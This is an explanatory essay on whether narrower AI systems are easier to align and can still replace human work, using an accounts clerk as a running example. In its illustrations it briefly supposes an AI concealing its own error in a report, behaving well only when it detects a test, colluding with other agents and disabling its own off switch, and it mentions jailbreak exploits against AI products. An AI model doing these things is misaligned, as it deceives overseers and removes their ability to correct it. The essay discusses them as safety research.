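# Can a less general but better aligned AI system replace human work?

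## The proposal and the four premises it rests on

Some AI safety researchers propose building AI systems that are less general than a person, meaning they can do or learn a smaller range of tasks. The researchers hope that such systems will be easier to align with what people intend and will still do most of the work that people do now.

A firm that wants to automate its accounts department, for example, could buy a general-purpose agent that can also write software and book flights. Or it could buy a system that does little besides match invoices to payments, post the entries and close the books each month. The general agent can attempt whatever comes up, including a puzzling letter from the tax office or a supplier's dispute over a bill. With the accounts system, an employee will have to handle such problems, but the firm hopes the system will have far fewer ways to do something wrong.

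Public bodies already face something close to this choice. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, recommends that an agency prefer a narrow tool wherever one would do the job and the data, methods and expertise to build it exist. The paper concedes that in many cases no such tool will be viable, because the training data are missing, the task is too new or development would cost too much. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also leans towards narrow tools for safety-critical uses in general, because engineers can apply their usual safety methods more readily to simpler models.

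Others have larger ambitions for the idea. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a research project at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, investigated safe trade-offs between general systems of limited capability and less general systems of higher capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "de-generalised" systems as a research direction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of a series on the alignment problem, considers how people might get the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task) without building superintelligent agents. One of his candidates is AI agents with narrow or uneven abilities, though he warns that such routes might be slower or more expensive.

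### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model is a single trained model, such as a large language model, that people use for many tasks without building it separately for each. A narrow system, such as a chess engine or a protein-structure predictor, is competent in one domain or a few. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength, called "weights". Developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or sound, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of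 thousands of specialised chips.

A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. Predicting the next line of a tax manual takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a chemistry paper, and the same network is trained on both. It can learn to do accounts this way without anyone programming in that ability.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means giving it a shorter round of training to adapt it to particular uses. They may train it on chosen examples, such as a large set of correctly kept ledgers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's ratings or an automatic check such as whether a sum is right. Fine-tuning can make the model better at accounts, but it is not meant to remove what the model learned about chemistry. A product that only does bookkeeping may therefore well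 have a general-purpose model inside it, and the firm in the example would need to ask its supplier which kind of narrow system it was buying.

A model that only answers takes in text and returns text, and a person decides what to do with the result. If a clerk asks it why an account does not balance, it lists likely causes and the clerk checks them. An agent is the same sort of model plus software ("scaffolding") that connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser or a whole computer. The software runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan and a first action, the software carries out the action and returns the outcome to the model, and the model produces the next action. An agent asked to balance the account can log in to the bank, download the statement, find the duplicate payment, correct the entry and write to the supplier.

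The strongest systems of 2026 are general-purpose, and organisations increasingly run them as agents. Frontier systems have become more autonomous, more general and more intelligent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., July 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Agent releases accelerated sharply in 2025. Early in 2026 the agent OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Users can now let an agent operate their computer, often with broad access to private files and email. Revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. Models whose weights anyone can download trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months. Doubts about agents' reliability and security still hold back their adoption.

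### Capability, autonomy, alignment and control

Capability is how hard a task a system can do within the domains it covers, and generality is how many domains it covers. Writers often conflate the two, but the proposal depends on the distinction, since the hope is to give up generality and keep capability. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues separate them, calling capability "intelligence", and add a third property, autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable at one task but is neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little capability or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be capable and autonomous but still narrow. Bengio and colleagues hold that systems with all three properties are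 the hardest to align or control.

However, the boundary between narrow and general systems is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) classes a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to various tasks in biology. Autonomy also depends partly on set-up. The firm can let its agent post entries directly or have the same agent queue them for a clerk's approval.

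Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers and users intend. "Tries" is used loosely here, because researchers largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and in practice most study alignment by looking at behaviour. An aligned system can still make mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without knowing. An accounts system that pays a bill twice because it misread a date has made a mistake. If it detects the double payment and then files a report that conceals it, because its training rewarded clean reports, it is misaligned.

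Controllability is the degree to which people can predict, limit, correct and stop a system, whatever its goal. A system can be controllable without being aligned. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the safety report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but because it was a weak system inside a game, the researchers could reset, retrain or delete it at any time.

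An AI system can also be aligned without being under human control. Suppose a firm gives an agent its bank credentials, lets it settle thousands of payments a minute on grounds no accountant could follow, and keeps no way to interrupt it. If the owners would have wanted every payment, the agent is aligned, even though they could not have stopped it from making payments they didn't want. Carlsmith allows for the same possibility on a far larger scale, with AIs that hold power and are neither "rogue" nor under human control.

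Finally, substitution means that an AI system does work in place of a person rather than helping them do it. A model that drafts reconciliations for a clerk is helping, and it becomes a substitute only once the firm no longer needs a clerk for them. Substituting for a person is harder than being useful to one, because an assistant can leave the difficult parts of a task to the person it assists.

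### Three ways to limit a system

One way to limit the firm's accounts system is to prevent it from ever learning the unwanted abilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two methods. A developer can train the system only on a limited dataset for the one task, or can "distil" it from a general model by training a smaller model to imitate the general model's outputs in that domain. A milder version keeps the model broad but filters particular material, such as protocols for biological weapons, out of the data before pre-training.

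Developers can also try to remove an ability after the model has acquired it. This is usually called machine unlearning, and it involves adjusting the model further to suppress what it can do in a chosen area. Researchers have to test separately whether the model has lost the ability or only stopped showing it. Shah and colleagues would ideally remove dangerous abilities entirely, but they say this has been technically elusive so far and may also damage beneficial uses.

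Alternatively, the developer can leave the ability in place and forbid or block its use. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse certain requests. Filters can screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring can flag suspicious users. The firm can run its agent in a "sandbox", an enclosed environment without access to the wider network, or withhold permission to send email.

These measures fail in different ways. An agent without permission to send email may still be able to write a very persuasive one, and it can use that ability as soon as an administrator changes the setting. Attackers can often get past a model's refusals with the right prompts, and one competition in 2025 produced over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI products. Someone who downloads a model's weights can switch off external filters. Bengio and colleagues rate filtering the training data as currently the hardest safeguard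 to remove through that sort of tampering. Blocking an ability can make a system more controllable, but it leaves the underlying model just as general, so evidence about blocked models does not automatically apply to narrow ones.

### The argument in four premises

The proposal assumes a generality-alignment tradeoff, meaning that with given methods, a more general system is harder to align, so giving up generality makes alignment easier. Even if this is true, the resulting systems would not replace human work if they were unsuited to it or if nobody wanted them. The full argument therefore needs four premises.

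1. AI systems can do much human work without the kind of generality that makes AI hard to align.
2. A system that lacks that kind of generality is easier to align.
3. Developers can give a system useful abilities without giving it the dangerous ones.
4. People would use limited systems, and limited systems would be enough.

Conclusion: AI systems that are less general and better aligned than the general-purpose alternative can replace much human work.

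The premise about work would fail if the important parts of ordinary jobs turned out to require the breadth that developers want to leave out. In the accounts department, this depends on how much of the job is matching invoices and how much is handling disputed bills or emails that only appear to come from the managing director. It would count against the premise if firms installed bounded systems and found that the remaining work kept most of the staff busy, or if several bounded systems could divide up a job only when a general one directed them. The phrase "the kind of generality" matters here because a system might be broad without being broad in the sense that causes trouble.

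The premise that narrower systems are easier to align could be tested by comparing systems that have the same capability and autonomy but handle different ranges of tasks. Capability and autonomy usually come with breadth, and one of them might be what makes alignment hard. If the narrower system showed misaligned behaviour just as often, the premise would be false. A single misaligned narrow system, such as the extremely narrow coin-collecting agent, would not refute it, because the claim is only that such systems are easier to align. Proponents tend to accept that narrow systems can go wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that narrow agents would keep some risk and might even collude with one another, and the essay *Keep The Future Human* compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which is not inherently safe either, and contrasts them with a pet tiger. Narrow systems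 could also turn out to be easier to control but no easier to align, in which case the premise would be false but the proposal would keep much of its practical appeal.

Dangerous abilities need a separate premise because a narrow system can still be dangerous. An example is a program that only finds security holes in other people's software. The premise would fail if useful and dangerous abilities drew on the same knowledge. To recognise a forged invoice, for instance, an accounts system has to know a fair amount about forging one. Bengio and colleagues point to laboratory protocols that serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and to harmful tasks that a user can break into steps that each look innocent. Evidence against the premise would be a model that loses its useful skills as it loses the dangerous ones when developers filter its data, or one that regains the dangerous skills after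 a little further training.

The last premise has two parts, and either could fail on its own. First, firms might choose a general-purpose system over limited ones because it is ready to use and needs no custom development. Using limited systems would then carry an alignment tax, which is the capability, money or time that someone gives up to make a system aligned or controllable. If the tax is high, cautious users may lose out to incautious ones. Second, limited systems might not do enough, and what counts as "enough" depends on the purpose. For a firm, it means getting the bookkeeping done. Carlsmith cares most about whether AI can safely help with the arrival of advanced AI, such as by making the next generation of systems safe and dealing with developers who take fewer precautions. Limited systems could take over a large share of office work and still be unable to provide that help.

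## What it means for a system to be general

The premise about work refers to "the kind of generality that makes AI hard to align", so whether it is true depends on what kinds of generality there are. An accountant who can already do a hundred office tasks is general in a different way from a trainee who can do none of them yet but could learn most of them within a year. People also call a system general because it has information about many subjects or has to cope with many different circumstances.

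### Four senses of the word

An AI system can be general in one of four senses and narrow in the others. *Breadth of skill* is the range of tasks it can already do. *Ability to learn* is how readily it takes on a new task with little further training. *Breadth of knowledge* is how much of the world it has information about, including people and itself. *Breadth of situations* is the variety of circumstances in which it acts.

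Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow in every sense. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Its program dealt with positions and moves and had no information about what a person or a computer is.

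AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, also does a single task. It handles a lot of variety within that task, because biologists can give it proteins that nobody has studied. But it cannot do an unrelated task unless developers retrain it, it has no information about the biologists, and it takes no actions in the world.

A system can have a narrow range of skills and still have to handle a wide range of situations. A self-driving car only drives, but it has to drive in snow, through roadworks and past a child chasing a ball. It needs some information about people to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do next, but it doesn't need information about what they think of it.

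A language model has very broad skills and knowledge. Its training text covers tax law and chemistry, as well as fraud, office politics and how developers train and test language models. It can often follow a new procedure after reading a description or a few examples, but it usually loses what it learned by the next session unless the surrounding software saves it. The range of situations it encounters depends on whether people run it as a chatbot or as an agent.

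A human accountant can probably do fewer tasks today than a language model. However, she can learn a new ledger system in two weeks and still know it next year. She also knows which colleague to ask about an odd payment and which parts of the job she is bad at.

| System | Breadth of skill | Ability to learn | Breadth of knowledge | Breadth of situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Almost none | Chess positions | Chess games |
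| AlphaFold | One kind of prediction | Only through retraining | Proteins | Takes no actions |
| Self-driving car | Driving | Mostly through retraining | Roads and the behaviour of road users | Very wide, within driving |
| Language model | Very wide | Quick within a session, little that lasts | Very wide, including people and AI | Depends on its tools |
| Human accountant | Moderate | Wide and lasting | Wide, including other people and herself | Very wide |

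Breadth of skill alone probably matters least for safety. A program that plays fifty board games takes longer to test than a chess engine, but the extra games are no reason to expect it to work against its developers. A larger set of skills gives a malicious user more to choose from, but the risk of misuse depends more on which skills the system has than on how many.

Knowledge of people matters because planned deception depends on it. To plan a report that conceals its mistake of paying a bill twice, the accounts system described earlier needs information about who reads the reports and what would alarm them. A system trained only on invoices and ledger entries might still learn by trial and error that a certain kind of report earns a reward, but it could not work out how to fool an auditor it had never dealt with. Information about itself matters for a similar reason, because a system that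 can detect when developers are testing it could behave well only during the tests.

A system that acts in more kinds of situations will meet more that its developers never tried, which raises the risk from unintentional mistakes as well as from wrong goals. The coin-collecting agent described earlier looked well trained until researchers moved the coin. The ability to learn adds a different risk, because a safety test covers the system only as it was on the day of the test. If the accounts system keeps learning from suppliers' emails, it may acquire skills that its developers deliberately left out.

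If this is right, a system with many skills could fit the proposal better than one with detailed knowledge of people. In language models, these skills and this knowledge are hard to separate because the same training on text produces both.

### Training for each task, or reusing skills

Two systems can acquire the same range of skills in different ways. In the report *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes a task-based approach from a generalisation-based one. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at least as versatile as a person.) In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. For example, DeepMind used one training method for its game-playing program AlphaZero, but trained separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, so the chess network could not play Go.

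In the generalisation-based approach, a system does well at new tasks with little or no training on them by reusing skills and knowledge it learned elsewhere. One of Ngo's examples is GPT-2, an early language model that did well on several language tests that OpenAI had not trained it for.

A firm could match a general model on fifty bookkeeping tasks by buying fifty separately trained programs. The difference would appear with a fifty-first task, such as filing returns for a new tax on packaging. To extend the task-based system, somebody would have to collect examples of correct returns and train another program on them, and in the first month there would be no examples. A model that generalises well may need only the text of the law. Ngo expects this shortage of examples to be worst in jobs like a chief executive's.

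The task-based approach has an advantage for alignment because people choose each of the system's abilities. A model that generalises can have abilities that nobody trained it for or thought to test. The distinction is one of degree, though, and a general-purpose model that developers have fine-tuned for one use combines both approaches.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to turn generality into a single number. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote the sentence as a formula:

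Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward when it is right.
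- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only admit environments in which the total can never exceed 1, so that no single environment can swamp the others.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
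- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times less than one that takes 10.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because an average over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to justify giving simple environments more weight. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that wrong.

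The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so the measure covers ability to learn as well as skill. In the coin game, an agent that keeps count will notice if the coins are biased and change its guesses. Deep Blue excels at chess but gets a very low score, because chess takes a long program to describe and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. The learner picks the best recorded action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

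Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

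The weighting is a serious drawback for judging whether a system can replace workers. An environment that faithfully reproduced an accounts department, with its suppliers and tax inspectors, would take a very long program to describe, so it would get very little weight. An agent could master the whole job and barely raise its universal intelligence score. The measure also combines capability with generality, and the proposal depends on distinguishing them.

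### Capability and generality as a curve

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) distinguishes an agent's generality from its capability using a technique from educational testing. The paper sorts tasks by difficulty and plots the share an agent solves at each level, which gives its "agent characteristic curve". Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls.

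Suppose there are ten levels of difficulty. Agent A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half the tasks at every level. If we plot success rate against difficulty, with each level one unit wide, the area under each curve is 5 (5 × 1 for A and 10 × 0.5 for B). The agents are equally capable, but A is more general because its curve drops from 1 to 0 after level 5, while B's stays flat at 0.5.

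A is more general than B, even though B solves some very hard tasks and A solves none. When the area under the curve is fixed, a sharp drop has to come late, so an agent with a steep curve has no gaps among the easier tasks. B has gaps at every level of difficulty, perhaps because it can do only one type of task, however hard, which is what people usually mean by a specialist.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo prefer area to average score because an average depends on how many impossible tasks the examiner includes. If the examiner added ten harder levels that neither agent could solve, both averages would fall from 50% to 25%, but both areas would stay at 5.

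They acknowledge that steepness does not capture whether the tasks come from very different areas. If every task in the pool is a chess problem, an engine that solves everything up to a certain difficulty counts as highly general. The curve therefore measures generality only relative to the chosen set of tasks.

The paper also defines "control" as the agent's own reliability, or how deliberately it acts, rather than human control over the agent. This measure is calculated from entropy, which is how widely the agent's possible paths are spread. Lower entropy means higher control, so an agent that always takes the same route scores higher than one that wanders at random. An agent that reliably disabled its own off switch could also score very well.

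These definitions are set in a toy world, a grid in which an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal and may fall into pits it cannot leave. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the chance that a randomly moving agent would reach the goal. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable, while one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is specialised. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

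Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that generality can both increase and reduce risk. A more general system can do a wider range of tasks, so safety guarantees for it take longer to construct. If its capability stays the same, it will also do worse on the hardest tasks, which may be the most dangerous. But people can predict its performance better once they know how difficult a task is. A firm with an accounts system like A could let it handle every routine invoice and pass anything harder to a clerk. With a system like B, the clerk would have to check every invoice, because B fails on half of the easy ones too.

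That is an argument for wanting some generality in a bounded system, but the evidence for it is thin. The argument comes from a position paper, with no experiment that varied an agent's generality and measured the effect on risk. The paper's most formal argument is that an agent with more control strays less from the successful path and so falls into fewer pits. However, control was measured only in grids where the agent usually succeeds, while risk was measured in all of them. An agent that usually succeeded in some grids but always walked straight into a pit in others could have high control and high risk.

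### Are people general?

If generality is relative to a set of tasks, then whether people are general also depends on the tasks considered. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. The paper rejects the usual assumption that human beings are the model of general intelligence and that existing AI systems fall short of it.

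Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox as one piece of evidence. This is the observation that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as walking, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. If human abilities were truly general, there would be no reason for this pattern. The researchers see it as a sign that humans are good at what their survival required. They also consider Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is extraordinary compared with other people, but a programmer can now write a far stronger chess program without much difficulty. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is less bad than the rest.

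Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They see the brain as general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

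Goldfeder and colleagues seem to be right on that narrow point, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested something similar. They noted that much of the brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher on universal intelligence than some machine learning algorithms.

A better reply, which does not depend on unlimited time, is that people learn jobs evolution never prepared them for. Ngo makes this point in explaining his generalisation-based approach. Evolution and childhood train people on tasks that differ from adult jobs, and adults manage those jobs by reusing skills they learned earlier. For example, a school-leaver can learn double-entry bookkeeping in a few months, though it is far too recent for natural selection to have adapted anyone to it.

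Goldfeder and colleagues could respond that people invented bookkeeping, and naturally made it something they could do. That is true, but it matters little to an employer. Almost all the work that an AI system might take over is work that people designed for one another, and humans are very general across those tasks. An employer can't infer from Carlsen's weakness against computers whether a clerk could retrain.

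The paper also argues that specialised systems should perform better than general ones, which bears more directly on the proposal. The reasoning is that a system with limited resources does better if it spends them on fewer tasks. AlphaFold is the main example. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every possible problem, and cases in which training a model on several tasks makes it worse at some of them. The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to, because it concerns all possible problems, most of which have no pattern, while real jobs have a lot in common. Careful reading, for example, helps with both contracts and invoices. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that joint training can help when tasks share a structure.

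The paper's own goal for the field is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything they do, and can also learn useful tasks that they cannot do. The proposed measure is how fast it learns new skills. Despite the paper's emphasis on specialisation, such a system would be better at learning than any person. A developer who wanted a system to stay within bookkeeping could be encouraged by the paper's case for specialists, but would have to avoid the adaptability it recommends.

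### Scoring breadth against a person

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how many tasks it must cover. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition requires autonomy as well as breadth of skill, so a system could fall short if it depended too much on supervision.

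*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts questions from human tests to measure AI on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

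| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories. One memory task is to format a balance sheet to a standard the user discussed with the model earlier in the week, which an accounts department would expect of any new employee. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers can hide such gaps by putting a long record of past work into the model's input each time, or by connecting the model to a search tool. They argue that these workarounds create an illusion of generality, and that the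 first would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

Human tests may also be less informative about machines than about people. Legg and Hutter note that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, the finding behind psychologists' notion of general intelligence, or "g". An employer can therefore infer something about an applicant's memory from her skill at calculus. The same inference would have failed completely for GPT-5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the question of whether an item adapted from a human test measures the same property in a machine.

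The total depends on the choice of abilities and weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and bodily movement, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities. They also warn that a system with no lasting memory could score 90 and still be badly impaired in practice. They recommend publishing the whole profile, and say the score does not directly predict which work AI will automate.

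*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points, because strengths can then make up for gaps. Its alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that one very low score pulls down the whole. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks for four of five subjects and zero for culture. Its ordinary average is 80%, but its geometric mean is 6.3%. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, because a true zero would make the product zero. The calculation must have replaced it with a small number, and a different small number would have given a different result. GPT-5, which had half marks for culture, drops only from 90% to 87.1%.

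The total of 57 is for a model from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* covers some later models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, but it uses different benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, estimated a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("Artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2028").

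More recent evidence on ability to learn comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI agent into a game-like world it has never seen, without instructions, and checks whether it can work out the rules and the aim. Human testers solve essentially all of these worlds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in one tailored to OpenAI's models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The difference came from memory. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard set-up lets the model keep only notes it chooses to write, while the tailored one also preserves its internal reasoning between moves.

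The foundation does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Even so, it is now hard to object to general-purpose models on the grounds that they cannot learn unfamiliar tasks. Analysts at the research firm Forrester, who classify Astra as an early form of AGI, concede that the learning they observed was confined to a single session, as Diario TI also reports. An accounts agent with that limitation might work out a supplier's peculiar billing system on Monday and have to work it out again on Tuesday, unless the surrounding software had saved its notes. This would inconvenience the firm, but the system in use on Tuesday would still be the one that the developers had tested.

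## What it takes to replace a human worker

The premise about work is that AI systems can do much of what people do without the kind of generality that makes AI hard to align. Testing this on a single job means asking how much of the job a system must take over before the employer no longer needs the employee.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a definite result, such as matching an invoice to a payment. A job is the set of tasks that an employer gives to one person, which changes as the business does. An occupation is everyone with the same sort of job, such as all accounts clerks.

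A system automates a task when it delivers the result without a person. To automate a job, it would have to do all of the job's tasks, including any the employer adds later. To automate an occupation, it would have to do that for almost every employer, from a large hospital to a builder with two employees.

Employers have usually automated tasks long before whole jobs. Weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but their work became fixing mechanical faults and keeping several looms running at once. When computer-controlled machine tools reached factories in the late twentieth century, machinists spent less time positioning tools and more time programming and monitoring the machines.

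However, a firm can cut staff without automating any whole job. Suppose five clerks each spend 80% of their hours on routine matching and posting, and 20% on everything else. If a system takes over the routine part, one clerk could in principle do the rest for all five, since 5 × 20% = 100%. The firm would then need four fewer clerks, even though the system could not do any clerk's whole job. A business with a single clerk would save the same share of hours but still need somebody one day a week.

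The calculation assumes that one person can pool the remaining work, that the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, and that the remaining 20% takes no longer once the routine work is gone.

### An accounts clerk's job

The table lists the main tasks of a clerk who pays a firm's suppliers. The last column is a rough judgement about whether a narrow system would be enough, and the answer would vary from firm to firm.

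| Task | What it requires | Is a narrow system enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Enter details from invoices | Reading many layouts of one kind of document | Yes |
| Match invoices to orders and deliveries | Comparing records | Yes |
| Post payments and check them against the bank statement | Following fixed rules | Yes |
| Send routine replies about payment dates | Looking up a date and filling in a template | Yes |
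| Close the books each month | Fixed rules, plus estimates for missing bills | Mostly |
| Sort out a mismatch, such as 90 boxes delivered out of 100 | Asking the warehouse what happened | Partly |
| Detect a fraudulent payment request | Knowing past frauds and recognising new ones | Partly |
| Settle a dispute with a supplier | Understanding what the other side wants and what the firm can concede | No |
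| Explain an odd figure to a manager or an auditor | Knowing the business and what the listener needs | No |
| Adapt to a new tax or new software | Learning a procedure with no past examples | No |

Most of the clerk's transactions probably fall in the first four rows. The work in the last row may come up only once every few years, but it could take her weeks.

Some tasks in this job need more than a narrow system. Settling a dispute requires knowledge of people, and handling a new tax requires the ability to learn. These are two of the senses of generality distinguished earlier, and both raise more safety concerns than a wide range of skills does. The premise therefore seems sound for most of the job's transactions but doubtful for the exceptions.

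### The chief executive and the shortage of examples

Some jobs consist largely of exceptions, and Richard Ngo, who distinguished the task-based from the generalisation-based approach, gives the example of a chief executive. He accepts that training a system separately for each task will achieve a lot where data are plentiful. He is confident that this approach will produce superhuman self-driving cars before the generalisation-based approach does, and he thinks it may automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers can gather the right data.

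A chief executive's tasks include setting the company's direction, choosing whom to hire and writing speeches. How to do any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its relations with competitors and governments, and on how all of that will change over the coming decades. Training a system directly for the job would take a great many examples. Simulation can supply them for games, but Ngo thinks it is virtually impossible to simulate so much of the world. Real chief executives provide far too few examples for reinforcement learning, which often needs billions of training steps even for much simpler tasks.

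He concludes that a system would have to learn general skills on other tasks that have plenty of data and then apply them to running a company, as people do.

Ngo allows that direct training might succeed with a herculean effort and help from other task-based systems, but he expects more general systems to succeed first because that route is easier. His argument still leaves a lot of work to narrow systems, because few people are chief executives and many spend their days on tasks with thousands of recorded examples. The accounts clerk does both kinds of work. There may be a million past invoices to train on, but only three past disputes with a particular supplier.

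### Redesigning the job

Employers can split up a job or rearrange it around the machine instead of automating it as it stands, as factories did with electricity. Owners at first used a large electric motor to turn the same long shafts that the steam engine had turned. The larger gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work.

An accounts department could similarly require suppliers to send invoices in one electronic format, reject any invoice without an order number and pay disputed amounts under £20 without argument. Each rule would remove the need for a kind of judgement that a clerk now makes. The job of Ngo's chief executive is harder to split up, because hiring depends on strategy and strategy depends on who is available to carry it out. A firm could give each part to a separate AI service, but a person or another system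 would still have to make the parts fit together.

Employers do change how they group tasks into jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study carried out with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways as they used more AI. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms divide tasks into jobs, and shows that AI can change the division even if it automates nothing, merely by reducing the context lost between one worker and the next. The model also implies that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while the firm eliminates the less expert role that used to do the automated task. For example, a rule that a qualified accountant must sign off the books could save the accountant's job but not the clerk's.

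The objection is strongest where the employer controls the surroundings. A firm can dictate formats to small suppliers, but not to the tax office, its largest customer or a fraudster. Redesign also takes time. The paper on GDPval, a test of AI on office work (described below), cites historical evidence suggesting that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because procedures, rules and habits had to change too.

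### Why the leftover tasks matter

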